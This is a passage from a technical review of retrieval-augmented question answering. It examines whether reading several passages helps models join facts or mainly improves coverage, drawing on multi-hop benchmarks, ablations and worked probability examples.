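When the share of gold passages stays the same, the number of training passages has a much smaller effect. On Natural Questions, Akimoto and colleagues tripled the number at three shares of gold passages. Scores rose by 2.8 or 2.9 points when the test prompt had the larger number of passages and fell by 2.0 to 5.5 when it had the smaller number. On TriviaQA, tripling the number raised scores on the larger prompts by 0.3 to 2.0 points, while a tenfold increase lowered them by 0.4 or 0.9. They found no consistent trend with the number of passages. Much of the advantage that Izacard and Grave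 found in training on 100 passages may therefore have come from the low share of gold passages.

Akimoto and colleagues also measured how the models spread their attention. They gave each model 60 passages, 3 of them gold, so equal attention would put 5% on the gold ones. In the ninth of the decoder's twelve layers, a model trained with one gold passage in ten put 21.8% there, and a model trained with three in ten put 11.3%. They then added one adjustable number that sharpens or flattens the attention across passages at test time. Tuning it recovered some of the performance lost to mismatched training, without changing the model's weights. One number can't add an ability to reason across passages, so training must partly change how selective the model is.

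Training on a mixture of prompts was a reasonable compromise. A model trained on ten passages with one, two or three gold ones, chosen at random, averaged 81.2 across tests of all three kinds, while models trained on just one kind averaged 80.4, 80.9 and 76.8. On each kind of test, however, the mixed model did slightly worse than the model trained only on that kind.

These results come from a small model answering short-answer questions, most of which need only one passage. They are a good reason to distrust any comparison that varies the number of passages without controlling how many are gold. They are much weaker evidence on whether training on several passages helps a model combine facts.

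### Larger models and the amount of training data

Experiments on larger models tend to vary only one side of the comparison. For example, *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) tests Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Natural Questions after different amounts of fine-tuning for retrieval. The scores are percentages.

| Passages at test time | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 200,000 examples |
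|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| 20 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 62.9 |
| 30 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| 40 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |

More training data raises the score at every passage count, but the score still falls by about 3 points as the number of passages increases from 10 to 40. The experiment varies the number of passages only at test time, not in the training prompts.

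Single-context training gets more examples than multi-context training from the same questions. In this table, going from 5,000 to 20,000 examples makes almost no difference on average, while going from 50,000 to 200,000 adds 1.6 points, so an imbalance in the number of examples could alone produce a difference of a point or two. The effect might be smaller in practice, because splitting up a prompt creates more examples but no new questions.

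Other studies fix the number of passages and vary their content. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) puts five documents in the prompt and varies the mix of gold and random documents in training. Uzunoglu and colleagues do much the same with eight. Few recent experiments seem to compare otherwise identical readers trained on one passage and on several.

### Search models that read one, three or five passages at a time

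The closest recent experiments involve search models, which write a search query, receive the top-k passages, reason about them, and can search again before answering. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, and training makes the sequences of text that led to right answers more probable.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asking for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. The model searches for the fragrance and gets a passage that names Britney Spears. It then searches for her birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi. After one more search to check the place, it answers. All the retrieved text stays in the prompt, so the model has both the fragrance and birthplace passages when it writes the answer.

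A model that retrieves one passage per search (k = 1) is therefore not a single-context model. Jin and colleagues allow up to four actions per question, so it can still collect several passages. It can also use a name from one passage to search for the next, which a reader with a fixed set of passages can't do. Varying k in these systems tests how many passages to add at each step, a narrower question than whether to read one passage or several.

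Jin and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, with k set to 1, 3 and 5. They tested each version on seven datasets: the five that recur in this literature; PopQA, which tests single facts about famous and obscure subjects; and Bamboogle, a set of 125 handwritten two-step questions. The table gives average exact-match scores, in per cent.

| Passages per search | Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA | Four multi-hop datasets | All seven |
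|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7 | 29.1 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| 5 | 51.8 | 31.1 | 40.0 |

Retrieving three passages per search gives the best results. Going from one passage to three improves scores by 7.0 points on the multi-hop datasets and 3.8 points on the others. Increasing the number to five lowers scores, almost entirely on the multi-hop datasets.

This ablation changed k in training. Jin and colleagues do not give a separate value for testing, but they probably changed it there too, since they attribute the weaker results partly to the model having too little evidence with one passage and too much noise with five when it answers. If so, each model was tested with the same k it was trained with, and the experiment can't show how a model trained with k = 1 would do if it received three passages per search.

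The drop at five may also reflect a problem late in training. Jin and colleagues tested all three versions after 500 steps. With k = 5, the training reward rose fastest during the first 200 steps, then declined and became unstable. They suspect this happened because noisy passages led the model to learn that retrieved text is often unhelpful.

The other reason is a limit of 500 tokens on retrieved text. Five passages of 100 words take up roughly 650 tokens, so if the limit applied to each search, the model received only the top three in full and part of a fourth. That small addition is unlikely to account for a loss of 5 points on multi-hop questions, so the instability is a more likely explanation than distraction at test time.

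*Erase to Improve* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with ESearch, a search model that learns by erasing faulty steps and retrying them. The experiment used two 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the base model and one already trained to follow instructions. All four datasets are multi-hop, and the scores are exact-match percentages.

| Model | Passages per search | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
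|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 20.6 | 32.9 |
| Base | 3 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 23.6 | 41.4 |
| Base | 5 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 24.5 | 42.4 |
| Instruction-trained | 1 | 40.9 | 36.4 | 19.2 | 37.3 |
| Instruction-trained | 3 | 44.7 | 41.5 | 23.2 | 44.6 |
| Instruction-trained | 5 | 45.5 | 37.4 | 20.8 | 44.8 |

Going from one passage to three improves all eight scores, by 1.3 to 8.5 points, but going from three to five improves four and lowers the other four. The confidence intervals for the three-passage scores are ±0.2 to ±1.1 points, so the small improvements at five may be chance. The losses on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 2.2 and 4.1 points, are too large to be chance.

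Wang and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the models for each number of passages. The three-passage scores are the same as in their main results, so they may have reused those models and changed only the number of passages at test time. If so, the prompts with one and five passages differed from the training format, and three passages could have scored better partly because the models were trained on three.

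*ParallelSearch* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found no such peak. Its model can split a question into parts and search for all of them at once. For "Who is older, Claude Monet or Camille Pissarro?", it can request both birth dates in one step, so it can receive two passages together even at k = 1. Accuracy rose with each increase in k, from 1 to 3, 5 and 10, gaining about 6% in total on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7% on HotpotQA. Most of the gain came between k = 1 and k = 3, and little came after k = 5.

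Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they varied k in training, at test time or both. In their main experiments they used three passages per search and, during training, the same 500-token limit as Jin and colleagues. Ten passages would far exceed that limit, so the continued gain fits best with a model trained on three passages and tested on more. If this inference about the set-up is right, a trained search model can benefit from more passages per search than it had in training, and the drop at five in Search-R1 came from the training process.

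The table below shows which parts of the four-cell comparison each fine-tuning experiment covers. "Few" and "many" are relative to the range of passage counts in that experiment.

| Experiment | Trained on few, tested on few | Trained on few, tested on many | Trained on many, tested on few | Trained on many, tested on many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izacard and Grave, both counts raised together | Yes | No | No | Yes |
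| Izacard and Grave, 100 passages at test time | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Akimoto and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Wang and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Zhao and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Akimoto and colleagues report all four scores, but their smallest training prompt has two passages. Jin and colleagues train with one passage per search, but their model can search repeatedly. So neither experiment trains a reader on exactly one passage per prompt and then tests it on several.

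### Related documents before fine-tuning

A reader model may also have learned to connect documents before fine-tuning, during pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. But developers usually fill each pretraining context window with short documents in random order, so the earlier documents don't help the model predict the later ones.

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Pretraining*, changed only the order of the pretraining documents. They used a retriever to find the most similar documents to each of 235 million web documents. An algorithm then built a path that included every document once, moving to the most similar unused document whenever it could. They cut this path into windows of 8,192 tokens, so the model saw related documents together. For example, reading that the World Cup had never awarded more than $10 million before 2022 can help the model continue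 a later document that gives the 2022 prize as $42 million.

Models of up to 7 billion parameters were trained on the same text, in either random or related order, for the same number of steps. None of the models was fine-tuned before the tests below, which are scored by exact match.

| Test | Random order | Related order |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 10.5 | 21.9 |
| SQuAD | 26.3 | 30.3 |
| Natural Questions, no passages | 17.0 | 17.0 |
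| Natural Questions, 10 passages | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| TriviaQA, no passages | 49.3 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA, 10 passages | 48.1 | 51.6 |

The related order doesn't improve the answers the models give from memory, so the gains must come from better use of the prompt. On TriviaQA, ten passages lower the random-order model's score by 1.2 points and raise the related-order model's by 3.6. The score more than doubles on HotpotQA, where the model has to read several documents, and rises much less on SQuAD, where one paragraph contains the answer.

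This is some of the better evidence that exposure to several related documents teaches a model to use them together. The comparison is well controlled because the text and the amount of training are identical. However, the HotpotQA and SQuAD prompts also included two worked examples, and the related-order models were better at learning from examples in general. They averaged 71.3 on seven text-classification tasks, compared with 66.0 for the other models. This general ability may account for part of their gain on HotpotQA. The question-answering scores are also very low by later standards, so the results may not carry over to stronger models, which have less room to improve.

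Shi and colleagues also trained a model with every document placed next to its nearest neighbours, which meant repeating popular documents many times. Although its neighbouring documents were related, this model scored only 20.1 on Natural Questions with ten passages, well below the random-order model. They attribute this to overfitting on the repeated text. Fine-tuning data that repeats the same passages across many questions might cause similar overfitting.

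Shi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may erase some of this advantage. After they fine-tuned the models on five long-text tasks from the SCROLLS collection, the average score was 34.1 for related order, only slightly above the 32.5 for random order. If so, a model with less experience of related documents can partly catch up during fine-tuning, and a model that already has this experience has less to gain from multi-context training. But the SCROLLS tasks mostly involve one long document, such as a story or a contract. A more direct test would fine-tune each pretrained model in two ways, on one passage at a time and on several, then test every version on several passages.

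## Whether the gain comes from joining facts or from finding the answer more often

Fusion-in-Decoder's accuracy rises as it reads more passages, which Izacard and Grave took as a sign that it combines evidence well. But accuracy could also rise because a larger set of passages is more likely to contain the answer, and this effect can be large.

### A gain without any joining

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each question can be answered from a single passage. The retriever ranks a gold passage first for 50% of questions and in the top five for 75%. The reader answers correctly 80% of the time when it reads a gold passage alone, and 70% of the time when it reads one with four distractors. Without a gold passage, it gets 10% right, from memory or by luck.

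One passage: 0.50 × 80% + 0.50 × 10% = 45%

Five passages: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%

Accuracy rises by 10 points with no joining of facts at all. The gain has two parts:

55 − 45 = (0.75 − 0.50) × (80 − 10) + 0.75 × (70 − 80) = 17.5 − 7.5

Better coverage adds 17.5 points, and the distractors take back 7.5.

Five passages remain the better choice until accuracy with a gold passage among distractors falls to a break-even level a, where 0.75a + 0.25 × 10 = 45. This gives a ≈ 57%, so the distractors could cost up to 23 points before the gain disappeared. In general,

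a = b + (c₁ / c₅) × (a₁ − b)

where b is accuracy without a gold passage, a₁ is accuracy with a gold passage alone, and c₁ and c₅ are the coverage of one and five passages. The less coverage the extra passages add, the less distraction the reader can afford. If 20 passages raised coverage only from 75% to 80%, accuracy with a gold passage could fall no further than from 70% to about 66%. Coverage and distraction can therefore make accuracy climb and then fall as passages are added, without any help from combination.

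Joining can also go undetected, because a reader that joins facts may show no gain from extra passages if the distractors lower its score by as much as joining raises it.

To test whether a model joins facts, researchers need questions that no single passage answers and a way to check that the model used more than one passage. They can run a reader on each passage separately and keep its best answer. That reader has access to every passage but can't join them, so a model that reads the passages together has to beat it to show that joining helps. Researchers can also remove a gold passage and measure the drop in accuracy. If that passage states the answer, the drop may show only that the model needed to find the answer. Removing the passage that links the question to the answer is a better test of joining.

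### HotpotQA, one paragraph at a time

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) ran both checks on HotpotQA. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to read one paragraph at a time. For each of a question's ten paragraphs, it proposed an answer and estimated how likely the paragraph was to lack one. The system kept the answer from the paragraph judged least likely to lack one. It scored 67.1 F1 on the validation questions, while the best system they list, which could use several paragraphs, scored 69.8 on the separate test questions.

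One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. A paragraph on the reserve names the bonobo, and a paragraph on the bonobo gives its old name, the pygmy chimpanzee. A reader can answer from the bonobo paragraph alone, even though the question appears to need both, because no other paragraph among the ten describes an animal.

People can take the same shortcut. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions. Those who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1. A second group saw the paragraph with the answer and the eight distractors, but not the linking paragraph, and scored 82.1. Some of that 5-point gap may reflect differences between the two groups.

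Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had distractors too weak to offer a rival answer, 26 contained details that a reader could ignore, 8 had all the necessary information in one sentence, and 4 had faulty answers. Comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first, were harder to answer from one paragraph. Using a set of rules, they classified 45% of these as clearly needing both paragraphs and 36% as possibly needing both. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on either group.

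About 80% of HotpotQA's questions are bridge questions and 20% are comparisons (Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022, *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*). Together, these figures imply that roughly 31% to 38% of the dataset needs both paragraphs, so an average score on HotpotQA mostly measures something other than joining facts. This is only a rough estimate because the hand-sorted sample is small.

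Harder distractors only partly prevent a model from answering without joining facts. Min and colleagues tested a reader that processes one paragraph at a time. Its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8 when they replaced the original distractors with paragraphs it had wrongly rated as promising, but recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it on distractors of this kind. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a reader new shortcuts, so a rising score during training is poor evidence that it is learning to join facts.

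The single-paragraph reader scored 39.1 when it searched 500 retrieved paragraphs. Adding the two gold paragraphs raised its score to 53.1. This 14-point gain clearly comes from coverage alone, because the model can't connect one paragraph with another.

### How MuSiQue blocks the shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from simple questions in five existing datasets, pairing two questions when the answer to one appeared in the wording of the other. To filter out shortcuts, they deleted the earlier answer from each later question and had trained models attempt it from its gold paragraph and nine distractors. They removed the later questions that the models could still answer, which left only 26.5%. They also had the models attempt the earlier questions without any paragraphs and removed those the models could answer from memory, which left 74.5%.

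Two further measures made shortcuts harder. The training questions share no simple questions, answers or gold paragraphs with the test questions, so memorising them helps little. The distractors are gold paragraphs from other questions, so a reader can't identify the useful paragraphs by their style or type of subject.

Trivedi and colleagues left these measures out to test their effect. The table compares the F1 scores of a reader that answers from one selected paragraph and a reader that receives all 20.

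| Version of the dataset | One selected paragraph | All 20 paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 42.3 | 10.3 |
| Without the filter | 59.2 | 60.6 | 1.4 |
| With a random split into training and test questions | 85.1 | 87.3 | 2.2 |

MuSiQue's filter removed questions that similar models could answer with a shortcut. Without the filter, models do hardly better reading everything than reading one paragraph, even though every question formally has two or more steps. An experiment on unfiltered questions would find almost no benefit from multi-context prompting, whatever the model's ability to join facts. However, by removing the shortcut questions, the filter also creates some of the 10-point difference in MuSiQue itself.

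A stricter version of MuSiQue pairs each question with a twin whose paragraphs lack the information for one step. A model gets credit only if it answers the original and recognises that the twin has no answer. On the test questions, the score of the single-paragraph reader drops from 35.7 to 2.3, while that of a reader that answers from several selected paragraphs drops from 52.3 to 34.8. A reader limited to one paragraph cannot check whether the information for the other steps is present.

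### Removing gold passages from newer models' prompts

A filter can only catch the shortcuts that its models can take. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (*REALHOP*, 2026) tested whether the standard multi-hop datasets still work for much stronger models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max). They removed the evidence for one step at a time and counted how often a model then failed a question it had previously answered correctly. As a control, they removed a similar amount of unimportant text. The table gives averages over the three models, in per cent.

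| Dataset | Correct answers lost when evidence is removed | Accuracy with all the text | Accuracy with other text removed | Accuracy with one step's evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |

The models usually still answered correctly in these tests, which include removing the passage that states the answer. They may have remembered the fact, found it elsewhere in the prompt or picked up on some other cue. MuSiQue is less prone to this problem than the other two datasets, but a high score on it no longer shows that a model joined the facts in the passages.

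Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions so that shortcuts would fail. They replaced the people, works and places with fictional ones, so a model couldn't answer from memory, and added complete rival chains of facts. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is in Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in West Museum. A model that only looks for a manuscript in a museum finds two candidates, and only the family relationship distinguishes them.

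On the rebuilt questions, removing the evidence for one step eliminated an average of 94.4% of the models' correct answers. With all the text present, they still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly. About two thirds of their wrong answers were the end points of the rival chains. This is the best evidence here that language models can combine facts from different passages. The experiment did not fine-tune the models on sets of passages, so strong models appear to have much of this ability without that training.

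When models fail at multi-hop questions, it may be because they don't notice the relevant passages. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) describes tests of five models with 18 documents in the prompt. Accuracy fell to the level the models reached for the gold passage in the least favourable position, while the distance between the gold passages had little effect. If connecting distant facts were the main difficulty, distance should have mattered more. Models that write out long reasoning before answering did as well with the noisy prompts as with the gold passages alone.

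### Fine-tuned readers given five passages or all of them

Coverage and combination are easier to separate when researchers record, for each question, whether all the gold passages reached the reader. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) did this for fine-tuned models in *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support*. They trained separate copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 4,000 questions each. One copy received five passages per question, chosen by a ranking model. Another received all the passages supplied with each question, which was ten for most questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and 20 in MuSiQue. They tested each copy on the format used to train it.

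The table shows how F1 changes, in points, when the reader gets the whole set instead of the top five. It covers 1,000 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | Questions with all gold passages in the top five | Change for those questions | Change for questions with a gold passage missing | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 94.8% | −0.2 | +40.8 | +1.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.7% | −1.4 | +28.0 | +10.4 |
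| MuSiQue | 31.3% | −6.5 | +22.2 | +13.2 |

The entire gain comes from questions for which the top five lacked a gold passage. On MuSiQue, these questions add 0.687 × 22.2 ≈ 15.3 points to the average, and the others subtract 0.313 × 6.5 ≈ 2.0. As in the invented example, there is a large gain from coverage and a small loss from extra text. Part of the loss may come from a length limit, which cut off the end of 14% of the full MuSiQue prompts.

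Improving the ranking model had much the same effect as supplying more passages. When Liao and colleagues trained the ranking model on each dataset, its top five passages included all the gold passages for 95.9% of questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 68.8% in MuSiQue. Reader models given those five passages matched models given the whole set on 2WikiMultiHopQA (79.4 versus 79.3) and beat them on MuSiQue (59.6 versus 56.8).

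Liao and colleagues also tested the same readers with different passages. When a question was missing a gold passage, they put it in place of a distractor, keeping the prompt at five passages. F1 rose by 28 to 42 points. In the other questions, they replaced a gold passage with a distractor, and F1 fell by 27 to 41 points. These experiments confirm that the readers depended on the passages, but the averages don't show how often they joined facts, because the swapped passage might be the one that states the answer or the one that provides the linking fact.

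The order of the passages also mattered, and neither coverage nor combination explains why. Two readers were given the same passages and asked for the lead character in the sitcom *Get Smart*. The one trained on the original order answered with another character, Agent 99, while the one trained with the gold passages first correctly answered Maxwell Smart. On average, putting the gold passages first added 2.6 points on HotpotQA, 3.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7.0 on MuSiQue. But the readers came to rely on that order, and the MuSiQue score fell from 65.1 to 29.6 when the passages returned to their original places. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning after fine-tuning may therefore come from learning where in the prompt to look.

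Coverage also matters for readers that aren't fine-tuned. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gave five openly available models the same questions with no evidence, three retrieved pieces of text, the full text or only the gold passages. The F1 scores below are for one of those models, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on 200 questions from each set.

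| Questions | No evidence | Three retrieved pieces | Full text | Gold passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 24.1 | 59.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Synthetic questions | 0.0 | 97.5 | 53.8 | 90.3 |

To measure how well a model uses its evidence, Xia subtracts its score without evidence from its score with evidence, then divides by the improvement from the gold passages. For the HotpotQA scores in the table, this gives (73.3 − 24.1) ÷ (76.7 − 24.1) ≈ 94% for the full text and 66% for the three retrieved pieces. The model also cited the gold passages more accurately with the full text, which suggests that the search had missed some of them. On the synthetic questions, the search found nearly everything, and the remaining text only hindered the model. This difference in retrieval can explain why the two rows lie on opposite sides of the break-even point, without any difference in the model's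 ability to combine facts.

The first column is a warning about raw scores. About a third of this model's full-text score on HotpotQA was available without reading anything.

### Answers that no passage states

Joining facts is one kind of inference. Another is working out an answer from clues in a single passage that doesn't state it. *Inferential Question Answering* (Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 7,401 questions that require this second kind. One asks which Spanish-speaking footballer has won the most titles. The passage mentions an Argentine who played for Barcelona, won the World Cup and received several Ballon d'Or awards, from which the reader should infer that the answer is Lionel Messi.

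The researchers took five hints for each question and made 325 passages from them, one for every possible selection and order. They excluded test questions that any of six language models could answer without a passage. They fine-tuned the retrievers and re-rankers but not the readers.

The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 90.2% of the questions when it received the best passage for each. To find that passage, Mozafari and colleagues tried all of them and counted a question as answered if any attempt succeeded, so a lucky guess could count. Accuracy was 50.4% when the model received only passages made from the right question's hints, with a re-ranker choosing the top five. It was 15.3% with the best real search system.

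The low final score looks like another coverage problem. That system placed a relevant passage in the top five for only 29.5% of questions. If the reader answers 50.4% of those correctly and none of the others, the expected score is 0.295 × 50.4% ≈ 14.9%, very close to the actual score. Relevant passages are hard to retrieve because the clues share few words with the question.

The dataset tests inference, since a model can't get the answer by copying. However, Mozafari and colleagues distinguish their task from multi-hop questions because it doesn't require several passages. Their system merges the sentences of the top passages and removes repetitions, so it gives little information about whether a model can relate one passage to another. A model might be good at inference from clues and gain nothing from multi-context prompting except a better chance of receiving the right clues.

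### When a passage is useful only alongside another

Retrievers normally score each passage by itself, so they can miss two passages that are weak alone but useful together. In *Beyond Independent Passages*, Ko, Jiang and Cheng (2025) tested AdaPCR, a method that scores combinations of passages. It retrieves five passages, adds the text of each to the question, and searches again for a passage to pair with it. It then chooses the single passage or pair with the highest score. They used Flan-T5-large, a 780-million-parameter model, as the reader and didn't fine-tune it. The baseline gave the same model the two passages that scored highest individually.

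| Exact match on 1,000 questions | Two passages scored separately | Single passage or pair scored by AdaPCR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training the retriever | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| HotpotQA, after training | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Natural Questions, before training | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Natural Questions, after training | 22.8 | 23.3 |

Before the retriever is trained, scoring passages in pairs helps on HotpotQA and hurts on Natural Questions. This would fit if a passage's value depends on the other passages mainly for multi-hop questions. Training the retriever to prefer passages that make the right answer more probable almost closes the gap. The remaining advantage on HotpotQA is six questions out of 1,000, which could be due to chance.

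Two passages can lead to the right answer without the model combining facts from them. One of Ko and colleagues' questions is which event led to the removal of the Spanish viceroy Cisneros, three years before Argentina adopted its national anthem. A passage on the viceroy's appointment helps the system find a second passage, which contains the whole answer because it links his removal to the May Revolution. Some of what Ko and colleagues measure as a benefit of combining passages therefore comes from finding the answer more often.

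Their example of complementary evidence has a similar weakness. The question is which band, Fireflight or Dirty Pretty Things, comes from England. The system retrieves one passage on each, but a passage giving either band's country would be enough to answer it. Min and colleagues classify a question of the same form, about which of two writers came from England, as single-hop.

An experiment on the reader itself gives stronger support for joint reading. Yavuz and colleagues trained three versions of Fusion-in-Decoder on HotpotQA. The ordinary version, which encodes each paragraph separately, scored 64.4 EM. The second version, which wrote the titles of the supporting paragraphs and markers pointing to their key sentences before the answer, scored 65.8. The third version did this too, but encoded the paragraphs in pairs, and scored 72.7. Each pair contained the paragraph that seemed to be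 the starting point and one of the others.

Coverage can't easily explain the 6.9-point gain from pairing, because all three versions had the same ten paragraphs. But the gain may overstate the benefit of connecting facts, because an earlier run of the model chose the starting paragraph, which also gave the final reader a strong hint about which paragraph mattered. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on a newer model, letting passages attend to each other added only 2.9 points on HotpotQA.

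### How large the combination gain is

Trivedi and colleagues report enough scores for a rough estimate. One of their readers selects a single paragraph and answers from it, while a similar reader selects three, five or seven. Both choose from the full set, which limits the difference in coverage. Trivedi and colleagues also estimate how much the second reader could score without connecting the gold paragraphs, using a test that presents parts of the evidence separately and combines the predictions. The scores are F1, and the last row is the third row minus the second.

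| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with one selected paragraph | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Estimated score without connecting paragraphs | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Reader with several selected paragraphs | 79.5 | 47.3 |
| Possible combination gain | 16.1 | 9.5 |

On this estimate, combining facts could account for about 80% of the gain from reading several paragraphs instead of one on 2WikiMultiHopQA and about 60% on MuSiQue, though it makes up only a fifth of the total score on either dataset. These shares of the gain are higher than they would be in practical systems, because these readers have the gold paragraphs available from the start and the questions are meant to require combining facts. When a larger k mainly adds gold passages that the retriever had missed, more of the gain comes from coverage. Questions that one passage can answer, such as most of those in Natural Questions and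 TriviaQA, may show no gain from combining facts.

Fine-tuning may add little to the benefit of reading several passages. Liao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder before and after fine-tuning with only the gold evidence in the prompt, so the model did not have to pick it out from irrelevant text. F1 rose from 73.8 to 79.6 on HotpotQA, from 68.9 to 84.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 55.7 to 74.7 on MuSiQue. Better joining of facts could explain at most these 6 to 19 points. F1 penalises extra words, so much of the improvement may come from learning to give short answers, which a model could also learn from one passage at a time.

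## Passages that contradict, repeat or qualify each other

Joining facts helps when passages fit together, but retrieved passages can also disagree, copy each other, or answer slightly different questions. A model that notices this could give a better answer than any one passage supports. The table shows four such cases. The Michael Jordan example comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found the other three in Google results and describe them in *DRAGged into Conflicts*.

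| Question | Passage A | Passage B | Answer from A alone | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Released on May 30, 2017 | Premiered on April 4, 2017, and ended on May 30 | May 30 | April 4 (A gives the date of the last episode) |
| When was Michael Jordan born? | The basketball player was born in 1963 | The professor was born in 1956 | 1963 | 1963 for the player, 1956 for the professor |
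| How many people have been on the International Space Station? | 258 as of May 2022 | 279 as of March 2024 | 258 | 279 |
| Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make buses faster | Driving gets Americans to work twice as fast | Yes | It depends on the city |

A single-context model given only passage A cannot check its answer against passage B. If the model also runs separately on passage B, a program can detect a disagreement by comparing the two answers, without joint reading. A model that reads both passages together also has the text behind each answer, such as an end date in passage B that explains the mistake in passage A.

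### Four relations and their remedies

Lee, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2025), in *CORG*, sort the relations between relevant passages into four types. They reduce each passage to a name, a descriptor (which may be missing) and an answer. "The Simpsons, Season 2, contains 22 episodes" has the name "The Simpsons", the descriptor "Season 2" and the answer 22. Two passages with the same name are then:

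- duplicated, if the descriptor and the answer are the same
- counterfactual, if the descriptor is the same but the answers differ (22 and 18 episodes for Season 2)
- distracting, if the descriptors differ (Season 2 and Season 5)
- ambiguous, if only one of them has a descriptor.

The name "distracting" is unfortunate because both passages answer the question, so neither is a distractor in the usual sense. For questions with ambiguous names, 34.7% of the relations among the top ten Bing results were duplicated, 27.7% distracting, 25.2% ambiguous and 12.4% counterfactual. More precise questions would probably give a different mix.

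Lee and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on passages with one type of relation between them at a time, and tried several remedies. The scores are answer recall, the percentage of words in the valid answers that appeared in the model's response.

| Relation | Ordinary prompt | Question in the plural | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting | 53.0 | 67.9 | 67.9 (plural question) |
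| Ambiguous | 49.6 | 51.9 | 53.0 (swap the vague passage for one with a descriptor) |
| Counterfactual | 44.6 | 50.5 | 85.9 (read each passage separately) |

Duplicate passages made little difference, so keeping one copy was enough. No single remedy was best for every problem. The remedy for ambiguous passages replaces the evidence rather than improving how the model reads it. After the replacement, the prompts are identical to those with distracting passages and get the same score of 53.0.

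When passages contradicted each other, the model reported far more of the answers if it was given the passages separately rather than together. This is the largest effect in the table, and it is evidence against multi-context prompting.

The full CORG system uses GPT-4 to classify the relations between passages. It drops duplicates and vague passages, puts contradictory passages into different groups, and has the reader model answer from each group. Lee and colleagues tested it with eight models on two datasets, scoring whether each answer was matched with the right descriptor. CORG beat a single prompt in all 16 comparisons. Reading every passage separately beat the single prompt in 13 comparisons and beat CORG in nine, but required more computation. CORG lists false answers along with true ones, with citations, and leaves the user to resolve the contradictions. Lee and colleagues did not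 test whether training would help.

### Copies and independent sources

Duplicates are harmless while everything agrees. They become a problem when passages disagree, because a model may treat copies as extra evidence.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and that each source is right 70% of the time. Two independent passages support the first answer and one supports the second. The odds of the first answer are

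(0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3,

which makes it 70% likely. If one of the two agreeing passages merely copied the other, it adds no evidence, and the odds return to even. Independence isn't enough either. If the lone source is right 90% of the time, the odds become (0.7/0.3)² × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.60, so the majority answer is only 38% likely. A count of passages contains no information about copying or reliability.

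In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models make this distinction. They gave 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or organisation, so the models could not answer from memory. Naming the sources shifted the models' answers. Overall, the models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then added support for a social media user who contradicted a government source.

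| Added support for the social media answer | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| A second user, with an identical table | 33.9 |
| A second user, named above the same table | 6.2 |
| The first user's table again | 30.0 |

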